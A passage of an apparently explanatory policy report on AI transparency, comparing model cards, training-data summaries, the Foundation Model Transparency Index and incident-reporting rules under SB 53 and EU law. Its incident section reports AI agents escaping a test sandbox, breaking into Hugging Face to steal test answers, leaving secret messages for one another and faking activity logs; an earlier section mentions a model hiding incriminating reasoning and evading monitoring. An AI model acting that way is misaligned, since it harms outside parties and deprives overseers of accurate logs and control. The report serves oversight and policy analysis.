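The Commission had reasons to ask for so little. Developers compete partly on their choice of data, and an exact list of sources with proportions would help rivals copy them. Publishing the data would also expose the personal information in it. Matulionyte, who favours more transparency, concludes that publishing whole datasets raises problems of privacy, trade secrets, cost and legal risk, and that each current approach suits only some datasets.

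The trade secret argument is strongest for licensed and specially commissioned data, which a developer has paid for and rivals may not know about. It is weak for which version of Common Crawl a developer used, since anyone can download that archive, and for the name of a crawler, which website owners need in order to block it. The template already makes this distinction. Most of the fields that developers have left empty are ones where secrecy is hardest to justify.

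Even a modest summary can help readers distinguish between developers. Maynard compared eleven models from seven developers and found that every developer ticked the box for public datasets, which didn't help readers tell them apart. But OpenAI and Meta said they had trained on user data, while the developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 said they had not. These answers could help a person decide which chatbot to trust with private matters, or help a company choose a supplier, although nobody has checked them. Before the template, readers had only a paragraph of prose in a model card, which they couldn't compare with anything.

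That comparison was harder than it should have been because there is no official list of summaries, and developers had published theirs in several formats, including PDFs, a text file and an interactive web page from which Maynard had to extract the answers. *Recommendations* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, proposes a central portal with an online form. This would cost little, reveal no secrets and let the AI Office see which developers hadn't filed. The paper also recommends that the Office test each field with the people it is meant for. Watching ten authors look for their own books would quickly show which fields help.

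The Commission may still ask for more. In September 2026 it opened a copyright consultation that covers the use of protected works in AI, with replies due by 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

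## Can model cards be compared with one another?

The European Commission gives every developer the same form for describing its training data. No regulator has written one for model cards, so each developer decides which tests to run, how to run them and how to report the results. A reader can often tell from a card whether a company's new model does better than its last one, but will find it much harder to tell whether Anthropic's model is safer than OpenAI's or Google's.

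### From two pages to 319

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, as a document of one or two pages. Its nine sections would cover matters such as the model's intended use, the data used to test it and its ethical risks. The developer would report results separately for different groups of people, so a reader could see whether a smile detector worked as well on old faces as on young ones. Each of their example models did a single job, and two pages were enough to describe the model.

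Google still describes its cards as "simple, structured overviews" in Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, but the cards for the most powerful models are now as long as books. A chatbot can write software, discuss a diagnosis or help somebody plan an attack, so its developer has far more to test.

| Document | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 system card | 2025 | More than 100 pages |
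| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card | June 2026 | 319 pages, about 517,000 characters |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card | September 2026 | More than 200 pages |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra system card | September 2026 | About 248,000 characters, without the figures in its tables |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon safety report | October 2026 | More than 90 pages |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 has about 86,000 words, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 41,000, estimated at six characters a word. At 250 words a minute, the first would take nearly six hours to read and the second almost three.

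Google's documents have changed most. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the company promised to publish its models' capabilities and limitations, but in spring 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, according to Fortune (2025). When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it "meager". Fortune also reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is separate from that model's card, has 12 pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alone.

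Google still publishes short cards for its lesser models, and some are short because they omit information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the model's full limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) likewise refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for limitations, acceptable uses and the approach to testing. Google lists 27 cards dated 2026.

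Even the most devoted readers skip parts of system cards. Zvi Mowshowitz reviews nearly every major one, and he wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he had to pass over various things because the card was 319 pages long. He explained in Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that by September he was concentrating on what had changed since the last card. That is sensible, but a long-standing problem may get less attention with each new card.

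### How dangerous is the model as a hacker?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all test whether their models could help with cyberattacks, and the table shows their ratings side by side. Google's column describes an older model, as recorded in *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The table is therefore useful for comparing the companies' rating scales, but not their verdicts.

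| | Anthropic, Mythos 5 (June 2026) | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Google, Gemini 2.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in the summary | Far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, modestly above Claude Mythos Preview | "Critical" | Below "Cyber Uplift Level 1" and "Cyber Autonomy Level 1", but past the early-warning mark for the former |
| Compared with | Anthropic's own earlier models | A level that OpenAI defines | Levels that Google defines |
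| Some of the tests | Exploit development, meaning turning a software flaw into a working attack | ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Hacking puzzles at three levels of difficulty, and eight challenges covering skills such as reconnaissance |

OpenAI uses "Critical" for a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Google calls each of its danger thresholds a "critical capability level", whatever the severity. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines these as levels at which a model could pose severe risk if the company took no extra precautions. A journalist who wrote that one model was "critical" and another was below its "critical capability level" would be comparing the models on two different scales.

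Thresholds for biological weapons have the same problem. Anthropic uses one threshold, CB-1, for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, and another, CB-2, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Google assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Even a reader who studied both companies' definitions could not convert one into the other.

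It is also not always clear what would put a model over a threshold. In an exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, expert teams used the model to write research plans on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The estimate for an earlier model was 8.4 days. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. If nobody states that number in advance, readers cannot tell what rule led from the results to the decision.

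*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes a good test of a model card. An outsider should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the precautions, and then to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the public gets a summary of the company's judgement.

### Attempts, tools and versions

Two companies can run the same test and publish scores that aren't comparable, because the score depends on how many attempts the model gets. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared the settings that seven developers had reported. OpenAI gave its model 12 attempts at each hacking puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure known as pass@12. It often allowed only one attempt on tests of whether a model could improve itself. Anthropic used pass@5 for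 long virology tasks. Google and Meta mentioned no such settings.

The number of attempts a model gets at each task can greatly change its score. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 10% of the time scores 10% on pass@1, 41% on pass@5 and 72% on pass@12. A model three times as reliable, tested with one attempt, scores 30%. A reader who saw only the scores of 72% and 30% would wrongly conclude that the first model was more dangerous.

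For multiple-choice biology questions, OpenAI asked the model each one 32 times and scored only the most common answer. That raises the score on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on questions it usually gets wrong, so the result can't be compared with a pass@5 score.

Scores also depend on which version of the model the company tested. Anthropic and OpenAI both tested a "helpful-only" version, which they had not trained to refuse dangerous requests, while Google and Meta didn't mention doing so. If a model refuses to answer half the questions about viruses, it can look incapable of answering them, and its score is a poor measure of what a criminal could get out of it after bypassing the safeguards.

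Anthropic's newest models complicate comparison further. Fable and Mythos are one underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block work on cyberattacks and dangerous biology, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos without them. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a hacking task, the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Mythos's cyber scores therefore don't show a company that buys Fable how its model will perform. Anthropic does state which of the two it tested each time. Google has also reused a model name. According to a footnote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google renamed the model it had earlier called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" because it had given the original name to a newer version.

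When a card does include rivals' scores, its publisher may not have run the tests. Anthropic generally takes figures for other companies' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards, though it sometimes runs the tests itself. One table can therefore combine scores from different testers, who may have used different tools and numbers of attempts.

OpenAI warns that even scores from its own earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the latest ones, because its policies, test questions and automated graders change. It has also dropped two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read, because recent models had nearly perfect scores. The safe method is to use only the newest card, where OpenAI retests its older models beside the new one. Even there, the older model may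 be a later version than the one OpenAI described at launch.

The cards change after publication. By the end of September, OpenAI had corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly, removed a chart and added appendices about other products. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and corrected it the next day, partly to remove a quotation from a different model. Both companies keep a dated list of changes, which insurers did not have to do for their original price files. Anyone who quotes a card should still give the date of the version they used.

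### Shared tests

Some tests appear in more than one company's card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 covers ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the two hacking tests in OpenAI's column above. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. ExploitBench can't rank the strongest models, because a model better at hacking than Astra could only tie its score. ExploitGym would be the better basis for comparison because models can still score higher than Astra did, provided that both companies used the same tools, time limits and number of attempts.

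Both companies also report a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, a firm that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Anthropic wrote in June, three months before Astra came out, that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on one of Gray Swan's benchmarks. An outside firm that gives every model the same attacks can make scores comparable without any law, but a company's claim to have the best result may no longer hold once a competitor releases a new model.

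### Buyers, regulators and researchers

Suppose a travel company wants an AI agent to read customers' emails and book flights, and its main worry is prompt injection. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Successful attacks fell from about 38 in a thousand to 2, which is a big improvement if the test resembles the company's emails. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 500 attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. The company can therefore conclude that Astra is a better choice than Sol and that it still needs a human check on large payments. It can't conclude that Astra is safer than a Claude or Gemini model unless it runs its own trial. Many buyers could do that, because they can rent all three models for an afternoon.

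A regulator can do more, because it can hold a company to that company's own scale. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with precautions for "High" cyber capability. Six months later Astra was rated "Critical", which under OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even for use inside the company. An official could ask whether those safeguards existed on the day staff first used the model. The cards don't help an official decide which of three companies to inspect first, because one company's "Critical" model may be no more dangerous than another's unrated model.

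Safety researchers get the most from the long cards. They can read in Astra's card that the model hides incriminating reasoning better than its predecessor did, and that it could evade monitoring in some tests when OpenAI instructed it to. They can study the methods and look for the same failures in other models. But they often can't repeat the tests, because the version without safeguards isn't publicly available.

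### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to score companies' openness on one scale. Their index uses 100 indicators of what a company discloses about how it built a model, how the model works and how people use it. The first edition, in 2023, covered ten companies, and the best scores were between 47 and 54 out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

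*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition, covers 13 companies. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the average fell from 58 the year before to 40. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared no information about their data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks. It concludes that openness depends mostly on how much each company values it, not on industry-wide pressure.

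The 18-point fall overstates the decline. The team had made several indicators stricter, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, and had added four companies, including the two with the lowest scores, xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average would be about 45, so the new companies account for some of the drop and the stricter indicators for an unknown share of the rest. As with OpenAI's cards, improving the test means that new scores can't be compared directly with the previous year's.

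The scores also depend partly on whether a company cooperates, because a company that writes its own report can point to documents the researchers might have missed. *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, and six whose reports the researchers compiled, including Anthropic and xAI.

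The index does let readers compare how much companies disclose, but it isn't designed to show whether their models are safe, or whether two companies that both report a hacking test ran the same one. The team also finished scoring before SB 53 took effect, and newer models have replaced all those it scored (Claude 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3).

### What companies have published under SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required a transparency report for each new frontier model and a safety framework from each large developer. Four of the large developers have published both kinds of document.

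| Company | Safety framework | Some of the system or model cards since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, beside its older Responsible Scaling Policy | Claude Mythos Preview (April), Fable 5 (June), Fable 5.1 (September), Fable 5.2 (November) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | GPT-5.4 Thinking (March), GPT-6 Astra (September) |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February), Gemini 4 Argon (October) |
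| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (2025) | Grok 4.20 (April) |

xAI's reporting changed the most. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no reported tests of dangerous capabilities for Grok 3. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, and the model's capabilities in weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. SB 53 may have helped, but xAI wrote its framework in 2025, before the law's requirement began, and critics had been complaining about the company's silence for months. The other three companies were already publishing long cards or safety reports, and SB 53 mainly makes it harder for them to stop.

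Committee staff in the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach". The governor had vetoed a much broader one in 2024. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) graded the new law against ten principles of AI governance, such as safety and accountability, and found that it met them only partly or vaguely. The analysis assessed the statute, not the documents, and a law this narrow was bound to do badly against so broad a list.

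A gap in the law could make model cards harder to compare. A large developer must review its framework every year, and if it makes a "material modification" it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define that term (DLA Piper, 2025). If a company changed a threshold from "can significantly help" to "can fully replace an expert", its next model might fall below the threshold even though the last one crossed it, and readers would need both versions of the framework to notice. The company would have to justify the change only if it counted as material.

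California would struggle to penalise a card for being impossible to compare, because SB 53 sets no template.

### The case for length

Experts need the detail that ordinary readers skip. When Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, it added that this was "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models, and that the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons. A label with a box for CB-2 would have shown only "not reached" and omitted the doubt, which is what a biosecurity official most needs to know about.

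Detail also lets outsiders dispute a company's conclusions. In June, Anthropic said that its AI had not transformed its own research, citing among other reasons that it saw no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. In November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and potentially three times. Mowshowitz used that estimate to dispute the company's decision not to apply its threshold for automated research to Mythos 5.2. He could hardly have done so if Anthropic had published only its conclusion.

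A standard form would also have left out some risks. The Claude 4 card was the first in which Anthropic assessed the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A form fixed in 2024 would probably have omitted this, and developers would have had little reason to report more than the form required.

A long model card isn't necessarily a good one, and a company can bury a bad result on page 240. OpenAI puts seven main points at the front of the Astra card and also publishes them separately as its *Safety overview*. One of the seven is the unflattering finding about hidden reasoning. Google published a post for general readers, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), alongside its long report on Argon. Such summaries make the findings easier to read, but each company picks its own points, so readers still can't easily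 compare the cards.

### The case for a short label

Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz proposes a standard fact sheet in Perault's *AI Model Facts*. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so it has a financial interest in keeping their disclosure duties light. Perault suggests six items:

- the knowledge cutoff, which is the date when the training data ends
- the release date
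- the languages the model supports
- the location of the company's headquarters
- links to the terms of service
- scores on objective, standardised benchmarks

Only companies that build base models, not startups that adapt someone else's, would have to publish the sheet and update it when something important changed. Perault compares it to the few facts that a website owner must register, and would leave further detail to voluntary system cards.

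On cost, he argues that a large company can spread the work of disclosure over a big legal department, while a startup may have no lawyer. This is reasonable in general, and small hospitals said much the same about price files. The argument is weaker against SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties, than against California's training data law, which has no size threshold.

Perault also argues that many proposed mandates would breach the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are most tolerant of rules that require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements. A federal appeals court blocked two California laws because they required companies to give opinions. One made companies assess risks to children online, and the other made social media companies report on their moderation policies. On this view, a state could require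 a release date but not a prediction about catastrophic harm. xAI also raised a First Amendment objection to the training data law, though dates and data sources look more like facts than predictions do.

The label would be easy to read and compare, but most of it wouldn't help a buyer choose a model. A buyer can find the headquarters or the terms of service in a minute, and SB 53's basic report already includes the release date and languages. Google gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 for Gemini 3.7 Flash but warns that in some subjects the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, so a single date on the label would mislead anyone who asked about those subjects.

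Benchmark scores are the part of a model card that could change a reader's choice of model, and they would need the most rules. Someone would have to pick the tests, fix the number of attempts and the version of the model, and replace each test once models scored close to 100%. Perault would include only well-established benchmarks that are easy to run, which would favor tests of general ability and probably rule out most tests of dangerous skills.

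Such a label could go at the front of a long card without replacing it. Besides the buyer's facts, it could give each developer's results on a few shared safety tests, with the settings beside each score. An outside tester could produce those results more consistently than the companies can, if every company gave it the same access. Anthropic already lets some external evaluators test versions of its models with and without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, but it runs most of its evaluations itself.

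## Will AI incident reports show where harm occurs?

Model cards mostly describe tests that developers ran before release, while incident reports describe things that went wrong. A good collection of incident reports could show which AI systems hurt people, how often, and whether the harm is growing. No report filed under the AI laws is public yet, and it isn't clear whether any developer has filed one in California, where the reporting duty has applied since January 2026.

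### The reporting chain

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model or its developer loses control of it; harm on a catastrophic scale; or a model's deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 |
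| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | An anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office | No publication required |
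| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants | 2 days for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The national regulator where the incident happened | No publication required |

The AI Act requires reporting "without undue delay", and the Code adds specific deadlines. Article 73 is a separate rule for companies that sell finished high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties on those systems.

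A Californian report can be very short. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. New York's form will have the same four items, according to IRMI. Europe's Code requires much more. A developer must describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and list its corrective measures. It must also send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

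Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but is not required to review the public's.

The yearly summary goes to California's legislature and governor. The statute's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The first summary isn't due until January 2027, and in August 2026 Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed nothing on AI incidents for the year.

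One event may produce several reports. If thieves stole a model in 2027 and used it in an attack that injured somebody, the developer would have to tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours, the AI Office within five days if the developer had signed the Code, and California within 15 days. Two states might then include the theft in their summaries with the names removed, and a reader couldn't tell whether there had been one theft or two. California and New York can accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule instead of their own, but Congress hasn't passed one. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* notes that the developer would still have to send New York a copy of the federal report at the same time.

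### The attack that California's law missed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its AI agents could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

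At a hearing in the state legislature on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Yet the attack seems like the kind of event that a reporting law should catch.

Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the attack had hurt nobody. The fourth, deception, counts only when several conditions are met together. Arnold and Llerena (2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*) thought the attack arguably met the conditions on deception and testing. The condition on catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because a break-in with little financial damage falls far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in losses.

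In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another on a message board and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking the logs looks like a clear attempt to deceive whoever was monitoring them. Cal OES had given its view more than two weeks before the report, when much less was known.

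That order of events supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection. To decide whether it must report, a company has to find out whether a model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown, which often takes an investigation. "The purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information," they write.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, and that none of them triggered SB 53. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which Mission Local says the law didn't cover either. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The public knows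 about these incidents because companies, victims or journalists revealed them.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If Cal OES has received no reports, outsiders can't tell whether no incident has met the threshold or companies have missed or ignored incidents that did.

Even if companies complied fully, incident reports would leave out most kinds of harm. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that the law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include disinformation, discrimination or environmental damage. They also said the law doesn't apply to systems governments use to score people, which can lead officials to deny them services or accuse them of fraud.

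Europe's Code has a lower threshold than SB 53. It covers a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured, so the attack on Hugging Face fits it better. If OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, the public may never learn what the report contained.

OpenAI, which opposed California's broader safety bill in 2024, now wants SB 53 strengthened. On 18 November the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting and let officials order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. The statute defines an incident, so the legislature would have to change the definition.

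### Counting car crashes

A low reporting threshold causes a different problem. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, has required companies to report crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at the time or in the 30 seconds before. The original order covered even minor scrapes involving self-driving cars.

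Several companies may have to report the same crash. If a robotaxi hits a parked van, the manufacturer, the driving software's developer and the fleet operator might each file a report and later a corrected version. Anyone who counts rows in the public data will then count that crash several times. NHTSA includes a code that links reports of the same crash, so analysts can remove the duplicates, but they won't be able to do this with the states' anonymised AI summaries.

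NHTSA's first figures, published in June 2022, showed that companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems over about ten months, 273 of them involving Teslas. NHTSA warned that the figures couldn't support comparisons between manufacturers, though many people read them as a ranking. It gave two reasons. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas many other manufacturers rely on drivers to tell them, so Tesla was likely to know about a larger share of its crashes. The reports also don't include the number of miles that each company's cars had driven with the system on.

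Some companies publish the data needed to turn crash reports into crash rates. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage, and its researchers have used 56.7 million miles of driving to compare its crash rates with those of human drivers.

In June 2025, NHTSA reduced its crash reporting requirements. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one, and they no longer have to report minor crashes of driverless cars that cause $1,000 of damage or less. They also no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance solely because a car was towed. The change should remove many trivial reports, but it will also leave out some hard collisions in which the airbags didn't open. Because counts from before and after the change aren't comparable, a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 won't prove that the cars got safer.

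NHTSA made these changes by amending its own order. Cal OES has no similar power over what counts as an incident.

### Twelve incidents or three?

Mileage is a denominator, the number you divide a count by to get a rate. AI incident reports also need a denominator. In this invented example, two developers report their incidents for the same year.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 12 | 3 |
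| Users | 600 million | 10 million |
| Incidents per million users | 0.02 | 0.3 |

B's incident rate per user is 15 times A's, but a journalist with only the first row would write that A's product is four times as dangerous.

With only three incidents, B may have had an unlucky year. A standard calculation for rare events gives a 95% range of about 0.06 to 0.88 per million for B and 0.01 to 0.035 for A. The ranges don't overlap, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

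The number of users may still be the wrong denominator. If A's users ask a few questions a week and B's leave an agent working all day, B's product may be in use for 15 times as many hours per person. A and B would then have the same number of incidents per hour of use.

The count also depends on how hard each company looks for incidents. If B notices every incident, as Tesla might be able to do for crashes through its data connection, but A notices only one in 20, then A really had 240 incidents, or 0.4 per million users, which is a higher rate than B's. Publishing the number of users wouldn't reveal this. A regulator would need to know how each company finds incidents, and preferably test it, for example by staging an incident to see whether the company's monitoring catches it.

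### Two million device reports a year

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports about medical devices for decades and now receives more than two million a year. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. The FDA publishes the reports in a database but warns against using them to calculate or compare rates, because reports can be incomplete or wrong, many events go unreported, and nobody knows how often doctors use each device.

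Many reports are late. In a 2025 BMJ study, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined about 4.4 million manufacturers' reports on medical devices from late 2019 to the end of 2022. About 71% had arrived within 30 days, and 9% had taken more than six months. Most of the others had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were late. A hospital that checked the database after buying a faulty device could easily have found no reports of the fault.

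AI makes the reports harder to interpret. Handley and colleagues (2024, *npj Digital Medicine*) read 429 reports about devices that include AI and judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them. Another 148, about a third, didn't contain enough information to tell. The database suits AI poorly because its categories fit failures such as a pump stopping or a wire breaking. An AI tool that reads scans can miss more tumours in one group of patients than another without malfunctioning, and a doctor looking at one patient at a time would have no event to report.

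Two million reports are too many for people to read closely, so the FDA has to sort them by severity and look for patterns. AI regulators haven't had that problem yet, but they would if California greatly lowered its threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53, lists sorting incident information among the design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

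Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the length of the report to the seriousness of the event. A company would send a brief notice about a wide range of events, including any that were unexpected, showed advanced skill in biology or hacking, or exposed a security failure. Only the most serious would require a full account. Companies could cover less urgent events in periodic, combined reports. This is a sensible compromise, but brief notices are the most likely to omit the detail that was missing from a third of the AI device reports.

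### What pilots tell NASA

Aviation has a system that collects huge numbers of reports and is still useful. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same mountain and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

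The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can send it an account of anything unsafe, including their own mistakes. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. If a pilot files a report within ten days of unintentionally breaking a rule, the FAA generally imposes no penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the reports, remove identifying details, and add many of the reports to a searchable public database. They also send alerts to people who can fix a hazard.

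The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year. Because reporting is voluntary, it can't measure how common a hazard is, but it isn't meant to. A single report of a confusing runway sign is enough to justify checking the sign.

Two features of aviation's reporting system would be difficult to copy for AI. Its reports come from individuals who gain something by filing, whereas SB 53 relies on companies, which gain little. Anonymity also works better in a large industry. A report of a misread sign could have come from any of tens of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies run frontier models. If NASA had removed OpenAI's name from an account of 700 agents attacking a model-hosting site, most people in the AI industry would still have guessed which company it was.

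### Confidential reports or public ones?

Companies tend to be more candid with officials than with the press. A developer that expects press coverage of every report has a reason to define incidents narrowly and to stop investigating once it has met the minimum requirements. Reports may also describe unfixed security flaws or reveal how a model helped somebody make progress towards a weapon, details that are safe to share with Cal OES but not to publish.

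This argument assumes that the body receiving the reports can act on them. Cal OES wouldn't have learned much about the Hugging Face attack from SB 53's short form. OpenAI could have complied by writing only that its agents had escaped a sandbox during an internal test and broken into another company's systems. Arnold and Llerena say officials would still need to ask how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how long the company took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. They want regulators to be able to demand answers.

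The METR and Redwood Research investigation shows why that power matters. OpenAI gave the researchers access voluntarily and set its limits. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. California's attorney general has since opened his own investigation.

Information can also remain inside the agency. The attorney general and Cal OES may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this omits the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send every three months. Arnold and Llerena think such assessments are among the most likely to contain information that matters to national security, because companies often use their strongest models internally before anyone else can.

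Secret reporting has already hidden device failures from American surgeons. For years the FDA let makers of some devices send certain reports to a database that the public couldn't see. In 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that in 2016 this database received nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions in surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, while the public one received 84 reports of stapler problems. A surgeon who checked the public database would have thought such failures were rare. The FDA then ended the exemptions and released the old reports. It also disclosed that it had received more than 41,000 reports about staplers between 2011 and early 2018, including 366 deaths.

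Although the FDA, unlike Cal OES, had experts and strong legal powers, the secrecy still left surgeons uninformed. Publication brings in people who know things officials don't. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, researchers at rival companies, academics and sceptics were publicly asking detailed questions about how the attack had happened, which Arnold and Llerena say improved everyone's understanding of it.

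Aviation uses both methods, depending on how serious the event is. NASA protects people who report near misses and publishes their reports without their names. When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, can demand evidence, and publishes its findings with the airline's name. An equivalent for AI would let companies report a contained escape in confidence but require a public investigation once a model had broken into someone else's systems. Under current law, California can't require either for an event like the one at Hugging Face.

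### A common form

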